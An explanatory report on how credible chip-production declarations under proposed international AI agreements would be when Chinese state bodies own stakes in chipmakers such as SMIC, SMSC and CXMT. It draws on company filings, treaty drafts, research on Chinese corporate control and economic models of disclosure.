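# Credibility of chip-production declarations when the state owns the chipmakers

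## What a chip-production declaration says and who makes it

A chip-production declaration is a government's formal statement to the other parties to an agreement of where the advanced-chip factories on its territory are, how many chips they could produce, and how many they do produce. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence. Most would do this through chips, because training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised processors that only a few factories in the world can make. Governments that accept such limits need to know how many chips the others have and how many more to expect.

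The government that signs the declaration (the declarant) gets its figures from the firms that run the factories. In China, the central and local governments own shares in several of those firms, so the state would be vouching for figures from companies it partly owns. Whether that makes the figures less credible depends on where someone could falsify them and who else has evidence about them.

No agreement that includes such declarations is in force as of early December 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military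 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The reports of the two meetings mention no commitment to declare or limit chip production, and the dispute over AI chips and export controls is still unresolved, as *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Research is also at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after that meeting, says that finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will take further research and testing.

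### From wafer to AI chip

Fabs are factories that make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Modern fabs usually use wafers 300 millimetres across. Over two or three months and many hundreds of steps, machines lay down films of material, project patterns onto them with light (lithography) and etch away what the patterns expose, until the wafer carries dozens or hundreds of identical rectangular circuits called dies. Manufacturers name each process generation by a length in nanometres, such as 28, 7 or 5. The numbers no longer match any real dimension, but a smaller number still means denser circuits, which AI chips need.

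The yield is the share of dies that work. Fabs guard this figure closely because it reveals both their costs and their competence. If a die has only a few broken sections, manufacturers often switch those sections off and sell it as a lesser model, so the yield depends on what the manufacturer counts as working.

A packaging plant makes an AI chip by joining a working processor die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other fabs, on a common base. A country with too little memory or too few packaging lines can't turn all its processor dies into AI chips.

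A government could declare quantities at several points along this path. At a minimum, it could list fabs and their process generations. It could add each fab's capacity (the wafers it could process in a month) and its output (the wafers it did process). The last figure, the number of good dies joined to memory and shipped, matters most for AI but is also the hardest for outsiders to check. A visiting engineer can estimate capacity fairly well from floor space and machines, but the evidence for yield is mainly in the firm's own test data.

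Going from wafers to chips takes assumptions. Suppose an AI die has an area S of 800 square millimetres, on a wafer with a diameter d of 300 millimetres. A common approximation for the number of whole dies, which subtracts the ones that fall off the round edge, is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64.

Suppose also that half of the 64 dies on each wafer work. The die size and the yield are assumptions and don't describe a particular firm. Each wafer then gives 32 good dies, so a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month makes 320,000. With a yield of 30% the same wafers give 192,000, and with 70% they give 448,000. Designs that put two dies in one package halve the number of finished chips. A fab can also make phone processors with the same process generation, so a wafer count without a breakdown by product gives only an upper limit on the output of any one product.

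### What the published proposals require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues ways to check compliance, several of which deal with production. Firms in key parts of the supply chain would register their facilities with a central verifier and keep chain-of-custody records, which track each component through every transfer and every period in storage. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories, partly to confirm that a fab has the "manufacturing capacity claimed", a phrase that presupposes a declaration for inspectors to check.

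Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think inspections could start within a year. That timeline assumes worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of September 2001. They report low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text. Article VI of the draft puts chip production under an international staff, the Coalition Technical Body. Monitoring begins with fabrication, covers processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly, and follows each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. If the body cannot track a facility, AI chip production there stops until it can. The United States and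 China, as the first members of the draft's Executive Council, could also cap total annual production, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

Article VI contains no explicit duty to declare capacity or output. By contrast, Article V, which deals with chips already in use, requires each government to submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. For fabs, the draft relies on monitors instead of a register and leaves their methods to an annex that nobody has written. Some form of declaration still seems unavoidable, because the body can't watch a fab it doesn't know about and the council can't administer a cap without production totals. A cap would also give governments a motive to understate output. If the council divided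 the cap in proportion to existing capacity, they would have a motive to overstate capacity as well.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including these two. They count six that include some tracking of chip production, three that include inspections of fabs, and two that include production caps. They write that most existing computing capacity, meaning the chips already in the world, would enter the system through declarations that governments make on joining. Chips made later would be controlled by tracking them from the fab onwards. They consider this workable because production is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processor dies and dominates advanced packaging, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues make a similar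 case but caution that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

All of these provisions apply to a fab because of what it makes, regardless of who owns it. Scher and colleagues come closest to discussing ownership when they note that governments would have to pass laws to make private industry comply, and that data centres could remain privately owned under monitoring.

This silence is defensible only if the proposed checks work as well as hoped. Scher and Thiergart already assume that the cheat is a state ready to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want checks that do not depend on the monitored party telling the truth. On that assumption, a government's shares in a chipmaker add little to the threat. But Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have not examined how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, which is where ownership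 would be expected to matter, if it matters anywhere.

### How a figure travels from the fab to the other parties

The example's count of 320,000 good dies starts inside the fab, where software logs every batch of wafers at every step and test machines record which dies pass. The fab keeps these records for commercial reasons, since engineers can't raise the yield without them. Someone in the fab could alter the count at this stage by recording good dies as scrap or a production batch as an engineering trial. This is hard to sustain, because false logs spoil the fab's own quality control unless the staff also keep a true set.

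The firm's head office then adds up the figures from its fabs. Falsification is easier at this point and doesn't require changing the logs. A manager can omit a production line, assign wafers to an older process generation, or report the yield of a bad quarter as if it were typical. The total goes to a national authority, which combines it with the totals of other firms. Officials there can leave out a firm, or withhold a plant's figures on grounds of military secrecy. The result becomes a declaration only when the government signs it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the natural recipient would be the Coalition Technical Body, but even that body is not fully independent of the declarants, since the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

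Misreporting, or supplying false or incomplete figures, can therefore start with the firm or with the state. A firm might deceive its own government to hide poor yields or forbidden sales, and the government would then unknowingly pass on the false figures. A government might instead deceive the other parties. If officials change the total without the firm's help, true records survive in the fab, where an inspector or a disgruntled employee may find them. If the firm cooperates and doctors its logs too, far fewer true records survive. Owning shares in the firm could help the government get that cooperation, though a government that can compel any firm on its territory may not need them.

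Some evidence does not pass through this chain, such as the memory supplier's count of stacks delivered and the packaging plant's count of dies received. Because Article VI covers memory and packaging as well as fabrication, monitors could compare these counts with the fab's own. The comparison is more informative when the declarant does not control the suppliers.

### Correctness and completeness

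Nuclear inspectors assess a declaration for correctness (whether its contents are true) and completeness (whether it contains everything it should). A declaration can pass either test and fail the other.

The fab with 10,000 wafers a month and a true yield of 50% can also illustrate a failure of correctness. If its government declares the fab, its capacity and its wafer count accurately but gives the yield as 40%, the declared output is 256,000 good dies a month, and another 64,000 go unrecorded. An inspector who counted wafers would find nothing wrong. If each unrecorded die became a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (a generous assumption), one month's gap would fill six data centres of 10,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still mostly detect a data centre of that size when nobody is trying to hide it, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

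A declaration can be incomplete even if every figure in it is exact. For example, a government might declare three advanced fabs but omit an advanced production line inside a fourth plant that it lists as a maker of older chips. Any audit of the three fabs would find no errors. Hiding a line in a known plant seems more likely than building a secret fab, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today. The draft treaty partly addresses the problem by extending monitoring to facilities that could produce AI chips, but it does not specify who decides which facilities those are.

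The usual auditing tools are better at checking a declaration's correctness than at finding chips it leaves out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with American export rules, not treaties, describes a method in which auditors draw a random sample of chips and follow each from the manufacturer to the final facility through contracts, shipping manifests and intake records. Even for export rules, the method needs a narrow scope because chips pass through so many intermediaries in so many jurisdictions. Auditors can sample only from recorded chips, so an unrecorded chip can't turn up in the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats checking declared uses of chips and searching for undeclared uses as separate tasks.

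Production totals also matter to that search. Koopmanschap and Barten use subtraction to estimate how large a hidden data centre could be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves something on the order of a million unaccounted for. Chips from an undeclared production line would be missing from both the worldwide total and the traced count, so the true remainder would be larger by the number of those chips.

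## Who owns and who controls SMIC, CXMT and the Huawei-linked fabs

China's production figures would come mainly from two companies and a cluster of young fabs in Shenzhen. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), of Shanghai, is the country's largest contract chipmaker and makes processors that other firms design. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), of Hefei, makes memory chips. The Shenzhen fabs have reported ties to Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips. Government money has gone into all of them, but they differ in the size of the government stake, the level of government that holds it, and the powers that come with it.

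State ownership means that a central or local government holds shares in a firm, directly or through funds and companies. State control is the power to decide what a firm does, whether through votes, appointments, the law or the Communist Party's organisation inside the firm. Influence is weaker than control, because a government that grants subsidies, contracts and licences can make a firm want to cooperate without being able to give it orders. A government could therefore own a third of a chipmaker but have very little control over it, and it could usually get what it wants from a chipmaker in which it owns no shares.

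### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the central government's main vehicle for buying into chip firms. It consists of three separate companies, known as phases. The central government started the first in 2014 with registered capital of US$15.5 billion, according to the South China Morning Post, and it later raised about 139 billion yuan. The second followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. The third, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about US$47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two together.

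The fund's shareholders are a mix of central and local bodies. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a January 2026 circular to shareholders, lists those in the first phase. The Ministry of Finance is the largest with 36.47%, the investment arm of China Development Bank has 22.29%, the national tobacco company 11.14% and China Mobile 5.06%. Together these central bodies hold about 75%. Investment companies belonging to a Beijing development zone, Shanghai and Wuhan hold another 20%, and nine small shareholders have the rest. The circular adds that the fund does not count as a subsidiary of its largest shareholder, so the ministry doesn't formally control it. In the third phase the ministry's share is smaller, about 17%, and the six largest state banks supplied about a third of the capital.

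Sino IC Capital manages the fund's first two phases, which also share four directors. It therefore makes sense to add their stakes together when estimating how many votes the fund could cast at a shareholder meeting, even though company filings list them separately.

### SMIC's shareholders

SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) gives the stake of the Big Fund's first phase on 31 December 2025 as 9.25% in one table and 4.79% in another. Both are correct, because the 4.79% counts only the shares the fund held that day, all through a Hong Kong subsidiary. The 9.25% also includes 357 million Shanghai shares that SMIC had promised the fund but did not issue until June 2026.

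SMIC promised those shares as payment for part of a subsidiary, Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC), which runs fabs in Beijing. SMIC already owned 51% of SMNC. The Big Fund's first phase had 32%, and four investors linked to the city of Beijing had the other 17%. In June 2026 SMIC bought out all five for 40.6 billion yuan, paid in 547 million new shares.

Share classes are a second source of confusion. SMIC is a Cayman Islands company, and about 70% of its shares trade in Hong Kong and 30% in Shanghai, so a holder with a tenth of the Shanghai shares has only about 3% of the company. The percentages in the table below are of all shares. The SMIC rows come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), with the small holdings added up. The rows for SMSC, the subsidiary that makes the most advanced chips, come from the 2025 annual results. The CXMT figure predates the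 firm's stock-market listing.

| Firm and date | Holder | Level of government | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 30 June 2026 | CICT, mostly through Datang | Central | 13.50% |
| | Big Fund, first phase | Central fund, some city money | 6.80% |
| | Big Fund, second phase | Central fund, some local money | 1.49% |
| | Four Beijing investors | City | 2.22% |
| | Guoxin Investment | Central | 0.51% |
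| | All other holders | Mostly not known | 75.5% |
| SMSC, agreement of 29 December 2025 | SMIC | See above | 41.56% |
| | Big Fund, all three phases | Central fund, some local money | 32.64% |
| | Two Shanghai chip funds | City | 19.19% |
| | Two other investors | Not counted as state | 6.61% |
| CXMT, before July 2026 listing | All state holders together | Central and local | 36.29% |

The central government owns China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a telecoms equipment company. CICT holds most of its SMIC shares through Datang Holdings, an older telecoms firm that it wholly owns, which is why many accounts list Datang as SMIC's largest shareholder.

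After the SMNC deal, the Big Fund is SMIC's second-largest known shareholder, behind CICT, if its Hong Kong subsidiary's shares are included. This ranking excludes HKSCC Nominees because it is the account through which the Hong Kong clearing system holds shares for many investors. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (Cao, 2026) ranks the fund third, which matches SMIC's list of registered holders. That list puts HKSCC Nominees first, with 54.82%, and shows the fund with only 4.17% because it leaves out the subsidiary's shares.

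The identifiable state holdings come to about 24.5% of SMIC. This is a minimum, since investors with less than 5% can remain anonymous inside the nominee account, and some of them may be state bodies. The total includes a 1.17% stake held by one of the Beijing investors, a partnership, and counting that stake as state-owned is a judgement. SMIC's breakdown of its share capital classes the partnership as a non-state holder, but SMIC also reports that a fund belonging to the city government has about 51% of it, while a private individual ultimately owns the managing partner. Without this partnership the total would be 23.3%.

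The central government's direct financial interest is even smaller. The Ministry of Finance owns 36.47% of the fund's first phase, which amounts to about 2.5% of SMIC when the stakes at each level of ownership are multiplied together. A stake that small matters little for its dividends, so any importance it has must come from the votes and board seats attached to the fund's whole holding.

### Who controls SMIC

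SMIC states that it has no controlling shareholder and no "de facto controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever directs a company in practice. Its reasons are that no shareholder has as much as 30%, that none nominates half the directors or can determine the choice of more than half, and that the main shareholders are unrelated and do not act together.

The last reason is the most important. CICT answers to the central government's asset-supervision agency, and the Big Fund's largest shareholder is the central government's finance ministry. Chinese company law does not treat CICT and the Big Fund as related, though an ordinary reader would, because it provides that state control of two enterprises is not enough to make them related. Without this rule, much of the Chinese economy would count as one related party. SMIC's statement can therefore be correct in law and still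 leave open whether its state shareholders would vote together if the government asked them to.

Even counted as a single block, the Big Fund and CICT can't pass a resolution at SMIC alone, because they have only 24.5% of the shares and four of the nine board seats. The Big Fund nominated two of the directors, Yang Lumin and Huang Dengshan, and Huang is also a vice-president of the fund. Two more, Lu Guoqing and Chen Shanzhi, have held senior posts at CICT. Four directors are independent. The ninth, the chairman Liu Xunfeng, is an executive who previously headed a chemicals group owned by the city of Shanghai. However, the block needs only one more director for a board majority, and small shareholders often don't vote, which raises its share of the votes cast.

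The purchase of SMNC shows how the formal safeguards work. Yang and Huang abstained from the board vote, and Hong Kong's listing rules required the approval of shareholders with no interest in the deal. The fund still got good terms, because SMIC issued the new shares at 74.20 yuan, about 35% below the market price on the day it signed the agreement. Chinese rules allowed this because they base the minimum price on an average over earlier months. The deal is therefore stronger evidence that SMIC follows the procedures for dealing with a powerful shareholder than that the shareholder lacks influence.

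SMIC's filings also contain promises from shareholders with stakes of more than 5%. In connection with the deal, they undertook to keep SMIC's staff, assets, finances and business separate from those of other firms they control, and not to interfere in its management "beyond its authority". These promises are meant to protect investors from a large shareholder that might strip assets or steer contracts to itself. SMIC's sales to CICT's Datang group support SMIC on this point, since they came to only US$17 million in 2025, out of revenue of US$9.3 billion. The promises don't cover a request from a ministry, which would reach SMIC as a government instruction rather than a shareholder's wish.

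The state also has other ways to influence SMIC. The company recorded US$223 million of government funding in 2025, against a group profit of US$989 million. In a letter in the same document, the chairman told shareholders that 2026 was a year to "serve the overall interests", which resembles a stock phrase Chinese officials use for putting national priorities first. The phrase proves little, but the funding is stronger evidence of influence because losing it would hurt SMIC.

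### The subsidiary that makes the advanced chips

State ownership of SMIC's AI chip production should be measured at its subsidiary Semiconductor Manufacturing South China (SMSC), not at the listed parent. TrendForce, a market research firm, identifies SMSC, which is based in Shanghai, as the company that operates SMIC's processes of 14 nanometres and below. SMSC's fabs would matter far more to an agreement on AI chips than SMIC's many lines for older chips.

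On 29 December 2025 SMSC's owners agreed to invest another US$7.8 billion and change how the company's ownership is divided. The percentages in the table are shares of registered capital, which the investors have committed but not yet fully paid. The last instalments are due by the end of 2026. SMIC's share rose from 38.5% to 41.6%. The share held by the Big Fund's existing phases fell from 37.6% to 24.3%, while its third phase took 8.4%. The two Shanghai funds' share fell from 23.8% to 19.2%.

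State funds own 51.8% of SMSC directly, down from 61.5%. They also own part of it through SMIC, which holds 41.6%. If the state owns 24.5% of SMIC, its share of that holding adds another 10.2 percentage points. The state's total financial interest in SMSC's advanced fabs is therefore about 62%, two and a half times its known interest in SMIC.

State funds supplied most of SMSC's capital but accepted a minority of its board seats. SMIC appoints most of the directors, and the directors it appoints can veto certain important decisions, so SMIC treats SMSC as its subsidiary and includes all of it in its accounts. On paper, nobody controls SMIC, but SMIC controls fabs that mostly belong to the state. A foreign government would understate the state's stake if it read only SMIC's filings, and would wrongly conclude that the state funds can outvote SMIC at SMSC if it looked only at SMSC's shareholders.

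The funds can vote, and with large stakes in a joint venture they can also expect to see its plans and accounts in more detail than a buyer of SMIC's listed shares would. This access may matter more to the credibility of a production declaration than the right to give orders, because it is harder for a firm to deceive a well-informed owner.

### The Big Fund's share sales

The Big Fund sold chip shares throughout 2025 and 2026. Yicai Global's *China’s Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong* described the first phase's sales in 2025 as part of a "planned, systematic strategy" across the whole supply chain. The fund's stake in the toolmaker Naura, for example, fell below 5% after nearly a decade. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) likewise attributed further sales in early 2026 to the older phases reaching the stage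 at which an investment fund sells its holdings.

The fund's first phase sold Hong Kong shares in SMIC, cutting its holding from about 617 million at the end of 2024 to 383 million a year later and 225 million by the end of June 2026. Its stake in the company fell from 7.7% to 2.6%. In the SMNC deal, it then exchanged its direct interest in the Beijing fabs for 357 million new Shanghai shares in SMIC, their parent. This raised its stake to 6.8%, not much less than at the end of 2024. It can't sell the new shares before 23 June 2027.

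Press figures from the middle of this period should be read with care. *大基金出手！沪硅产业、德邦科技等遭减持* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that the fund's stake in SMIC fell from 8.08% to 7.99% on 26 May 2026. These figures fit the fund's known holdings before and after that date only if they include the Shanghai shares that SMIC had yet to issue. Without those shares, the fund held roughly 3.5%.

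The sales did not visibly change who runs SMIC. Its August 2026 results list the same nine directors as in March, including both of the fund's nominees. CICT also sold 42 million shares in the first half of the year but remained the largest shareholder. At SMSC, the Big Fund's combined share fell by five percentage points, even though its newest phase was putting money in. The state appears to be moving capital from mature holdings to new ones rather than leaving the industry.

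Even a small sale can reduce what outsiders learn about a state fund's later actions, because Chinese disclosure rules are strictest for shareholders above 5%. 黄 (2026), in *芯原股份，遭国家大基金减持！*, reported that on 31 August the fund cut its stake in the chip designer VeriSilicon from 5.09% to exactly 5.00%, after which it no longer counted as a shareholder above 5%. VeriSilicon announced that control of the company would not change, which is surely true of such a small sale.

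### CXMT and the city of Hefei

The city government of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, started CXMT in 2016 with Zhu Yiming, the founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, to make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Under a 2017 agreement, Hefei's industrial investment company was to raise four-fifths of the project's 18 billion yuan and GigaDevice the rest. Few private investors would have taken such a risk, because three foreign firms dominated the DRAM market and China had no successful producer.

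Before CXMT listed in July 2026, state holders owned 36.29% of its total shares. The Big Fund's second phase held 8.73% of the total and Anhui province's investment group held 7.91%. The largest single shareholder held 21.67%. The new shares sold in the listing have since diluted these stakes. Like SMIC, CXMT declared no controlling shareholder.

CXMT's declaration rests on the same kind of arithmetic as SMIC's, but the two companies began differently. SMIC started in 2000 as a venture with foreign capital, and state shareholders joined later. A local government helped found CXMT, chose its site and raised most of the money. The government may keep much of its authority even after its stake has shrunk, because the company still depends on the city for land, power, credit and approval of new buildings. This dependence doesn't appear in shareholder tables, and it doesn't prove that the city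 controls the company. Zhu, an entrepreneur, has led CXMT for most of its life, and he and the city depend equally on each other because the city has no memory engineers of its own.

The central government would sign a production declaration, but the local governments that own parts of the fabs would not. Hefei, Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen hold their stakes through investment companies, and they want jobs, tax revenue and a return on large, risky investments of public money. A city that has promised the central government a successful fab has a reason to exaggerate the fab's output to it, or to hide some of that output if production is capped. The state is therefore not a single owner, and the central government might be among those deceived.

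### The Shenzhen fabs and Huawei

There is much less evidence about who owns PXW (short for Pengxinwei), Pensun and the memory maker SwaySure. All three are young companies in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. They had not listed their shares when journalists began to write about them, so there were no filings like SMIC's to consult. News reports from 2023 onwards, drawing on business registrations and anonymous sources, identify their owner as Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-owned investment company. Without audited percentages, the three fabs can't be listed in the table on the same basis as the others.

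Huawei's links to the chipmaker SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier are disputed. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Huawei was running its own advanced chip line in Shenzhen's Guanlan district, beside sites of both firms. People in the industry told the newspaper that Huawei had helped the two firms find investors and had shared staff and technology with them, but Huawei denied any connection with either.

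The denial and the reports could both be accurate in a narrow sense. If the city holds the shares, Huawei has no ownership to disclose. But if Huawei's engineers run the equipment and Huawei buys the chips, it may still decide what the fabs make. A private firm would then control fabs that the city owns, which is the reverse of the usual worry about state-owned companies. If an agreement made owners responsible for reporting, the duty would fall on an investment company in Shenzhen that may know little about yields.

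### Whether shareholding measures control

The American law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng gave the best-known account of such cases in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They argued that the Chinese state has less power over the firms it owns than its shares suggest, and more over the firms it doesn't own.

Milhaupt and Zheng pointed to the weakness of the agency that holds the central government's shares in state-owned firms. It supervises companies whose chiefs may equal or outrank its own officials, and the Communist Party, rather than the agency, fills the most important posts. Managers of large state firms have therefore been able to keep most of the profits and pursue their own plans. Milhaupt and Zheng also showed that success among private firms is closely linked to political standing. In 95 of the 100 largest, they found, the founder or controlling owner was serving or had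 served in a body such as a people's congress or political advisory conference. Private firms also need government licences and credit from state banks, and officials can summon their managers or reorganise a whole industry without the state owning a share.

From this they concluded that large Chinese firms are alike, whoever owns them, in market dominance, subsidies, closeness to those in power and their role in carrying out state policy. They described the relationship more as firms capturing the state than as the state owning firms. Firms grow large by winning official favour, and then help shape what officials do.

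The Chinese state has no formal stake in Huawei. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns less than 1%, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees and says that no government body holds shares in it. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke disputed this in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019). In their reading, the committee owns the shares and employees have only a contractual right to a share of the profits. If the committee works as Chinese unions generally do, they argue, it answers to a union hierarchy under the Party. Huawei replied that the committee is only the legal form for an employee scheme and that the union hierarchy has no say in the business. Too little is public about how the committee works to settle the dispute.

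Milhaupt and Zheng's approach makes that dispute less important, because Huawei looks much like a favoured state firm on all four of their measures. It is dominant in its market, and its annual reports record government grants. When American sanctions forced it to sell its Honor phone business in 2020, the buyers included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Its AI chips are central to the national policy of replacing foreign ones. If the reports from Guanlan are right, the city even built fabs to suit Huawei's needs, in which case Huawei was influencing the city's decisions more than following its orders.

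This evidence shows that Huawei and the state share interests and depend on each other, but not that officials can dictate Huawei's figures. The theory is weak here because nearly every large company in China has subsidies and political connections, so having them doesn't distinguish a firm that would falsify records on request from one that would refuse. Many big firms elsewhere, such as defence contractors, have them too.

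Later evidence also suggests that ownership still matters. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Milhaupt himself, in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), examined a Party campaign to have companies write its role into their charters. State-owned firms did so far more often than private ones, and the private firms that did tended to be politically connected. State shareholding therefore made it easier for the Party to gain a formal role in corporate decisions. Similarly, the Big Fund's stakes, which include a third of SMSC and bring it two directors at SMIC, give it regular access to information that officials would have to demand from Huawei.

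## Does state ownership make a declaration less believable?

The case for distrusting figures from state-owned chipmakers rests on what common ownership does to the people who might dispute them. It has four steps:

1. A statement becomes more believable when somebody who could contradict it, and has a reason to, lets it stand.
2. If the state owns the firm that supplies the figures, and perhaps that firm's suppliers and customers too, fewer such people are left.
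3. A firm also has less to fear from a regulator that belongs to its owner.
4. A declaration based on a state-owned firm's figures therefore deserves less belief than one based on a private firm's.

State ownership makes a declaration less believable only if it makes falsification easier, or harder to catch, than it would be if private investors owned the same fabs in the same country. Showing that a government could falsify its own firms' figures is therefore not enough.

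### Two ways for a declaration to be false

A firm or city may give the central government false figures, or the central government may falsify them itself. State ownership affects these two kinds of misreporting differently, and evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other.

China's economic statistics show how persistent deception from below can be. Bernard Aw, an economist at the credit insurer Coface, told Fortune (2024) that the more serious criticism of Chinese data concerns deliberate falsification by local governments. Dan Wang of Hang Seng Bank China explained the motive to the magazine: superiors judge and promote local officials by their economic results, so officials sometimes overstate the results and understate local problems. In a case that Taipei Times (2009) reported, officials in Chongqing had statisticians add a zero to the value of local business,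 which turned 3 million yuan into 30 million. According to the same article, the national statistics bureau found in 2005 that local figures added up to 2.66 trillion yuan more than the country's real output. (The article equates this with 3.9%, which can't be right, because the whole economy was then smaller than 20 trillion yuan.)

Officials often work together to build up achievements that satisfy their superiors or to cover up problems in carrying out policy. *Collusion among Local Governments*, by the sociologist Zhou (2022), describes alliances that do this across offices and levels of government. *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (Zhou, 2010) traces these alliances to the way the bureaucracy works, which suggests that replacing individual officials would not end them.

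The central government has tried to stop the practice by law. The South China Morning Post reported that Kang Yi, the head of the statistics bureau, spoke of "persistent data fabrication" and ineffective supervision as the legislature began to review changes to the Statistics Law in 2024. Trivium China's *Lawmakers aim to better combat data fraud* (2024) lists the main changes: local officials may not order subordinate bodies to falsify data, local leaders are responsible for fraud in their area, and the maximum fine rises to 500,000 yuan. A spokesperson for the legislature conceded that fraud had continued "despite repeated sanctions", according to The Standard's *China's top legislative body approves amended statistics law to combat data fraud*. Article 9 of the *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) makes local governments responsible for preventing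 and punishing falsification. If the same rule applied to chip figures, a city that owned part of a fab would be policing reports about its own investment.

The central government also collects evidence that doesn't depend on local officials. Its revised rules for the agricultural census, in force since May 2026, add remote sensing and spot checks after the count, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on national agricultural census* (2026). The parties to a chip agreement would have to check one another's declarations in much the same way.

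General economic statistics are only a rough guide to chip figures. A count of wafers is easier to check than a province's output, and officials can inflate figures for businesses their city doesn't own. But the record shows that a central government can be misled by false figures, with or without state ownership. Ownership adds a motive to falsify them, because a city that has invested in a fab also wants to protect its money.

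### Who could contradict the figures

Economic models of when rivalry brings out the truth give good support to the first premise. Most of them assume that people can withhold evidence but can't forge it. In these models, if every fact has somebody who wants it known, all the facts come out. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes an earlier model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which an employer does better with two advocates on opposite sides than with one unbiased investigator, because the two either find more information or cost less.

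However, Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a well-informed and suitably sceptical decision maker may not need competing sources, because he can assume the worst about anything a source leaves out. Suppose the other parties know that a fab has 40 lithography machines, but its declaration accounts for only 30. They can assume that the other ten are making AI chips until they see evidence to the contrary. The declarant then has a reason to provide that evidence, even if it owns every firm involved. A recipient who doesn't know how many machines there are can't reason this way, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between sources does not generally make up for that ignorance.

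As for the second premise, a common owner can sometimes increase the amount of information companies reveal. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy it only if they are more than 50% sure it will work well. Each company can let patients find out how well its drug works for them or keep quiet.

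If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%. So each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. A single owner of both would reveal everything, because that maximizes total sales.

The result reverses if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then gains by revealing how well its rival's drug works, and a merger can only reduce what patients learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competing sources are sure to reveal no less than colluding ones, whatever their interests, only if each source alone could reveal as much as all of them together.

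Chipmaking lies between these cases. SMIC and CXMT each know their own yields but can reveal little about the other's. A packaging plant, though, counts the processor dies it receives, so it can contradict a fab that declares fewer than it delivered. The plant can't reveal how many dies the fab sent elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that separate owners would be more informative. But the reasoning suggests that outsiders should worry less about a state that owns several fabs than about one that owns a fab and the firms that handle its products.

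Private rivals may also all keep quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that each source may hold back when sources disclose in turn, in case its disclosure prompts others to reveal something worse. A private packaging firm that depends on one fab for most of its orders would have a more obvious reason to stay silent. And state ownership doesn't remove everyone who could object. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose include employee interviews and checks for unauthorised production. The staff of a state-owned fab know as much about its production lines as the staff of a private one.

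### When three confirmations count as one

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows the cost of losing independent sources. Suppose that before any checks the odds that a declaration is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. Three sources then confirm it. Each is three times likelier to do so if the declaration is true than if it is false. If the sources are independent, each confirmation multiplies the odds by three:

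4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 to 1, or 99%.

If the three sources are independent, the chance that the declaration is false is 1%. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the odds that it is true rise only once, to 12 to 1, and the chance that it is false is 8%. If all three would confirm the declaration whether or not it was true, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the chance that it is false is 20%.

Sources often repeat the same data, whoever owns the fabs. A firm's accounts, a ministry's total and the signed declaration may all come from the same factory database, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. State ownership matters more for sources that keep their own records, such as the packaging plant, because the state may be able to make them agree with the declaration.

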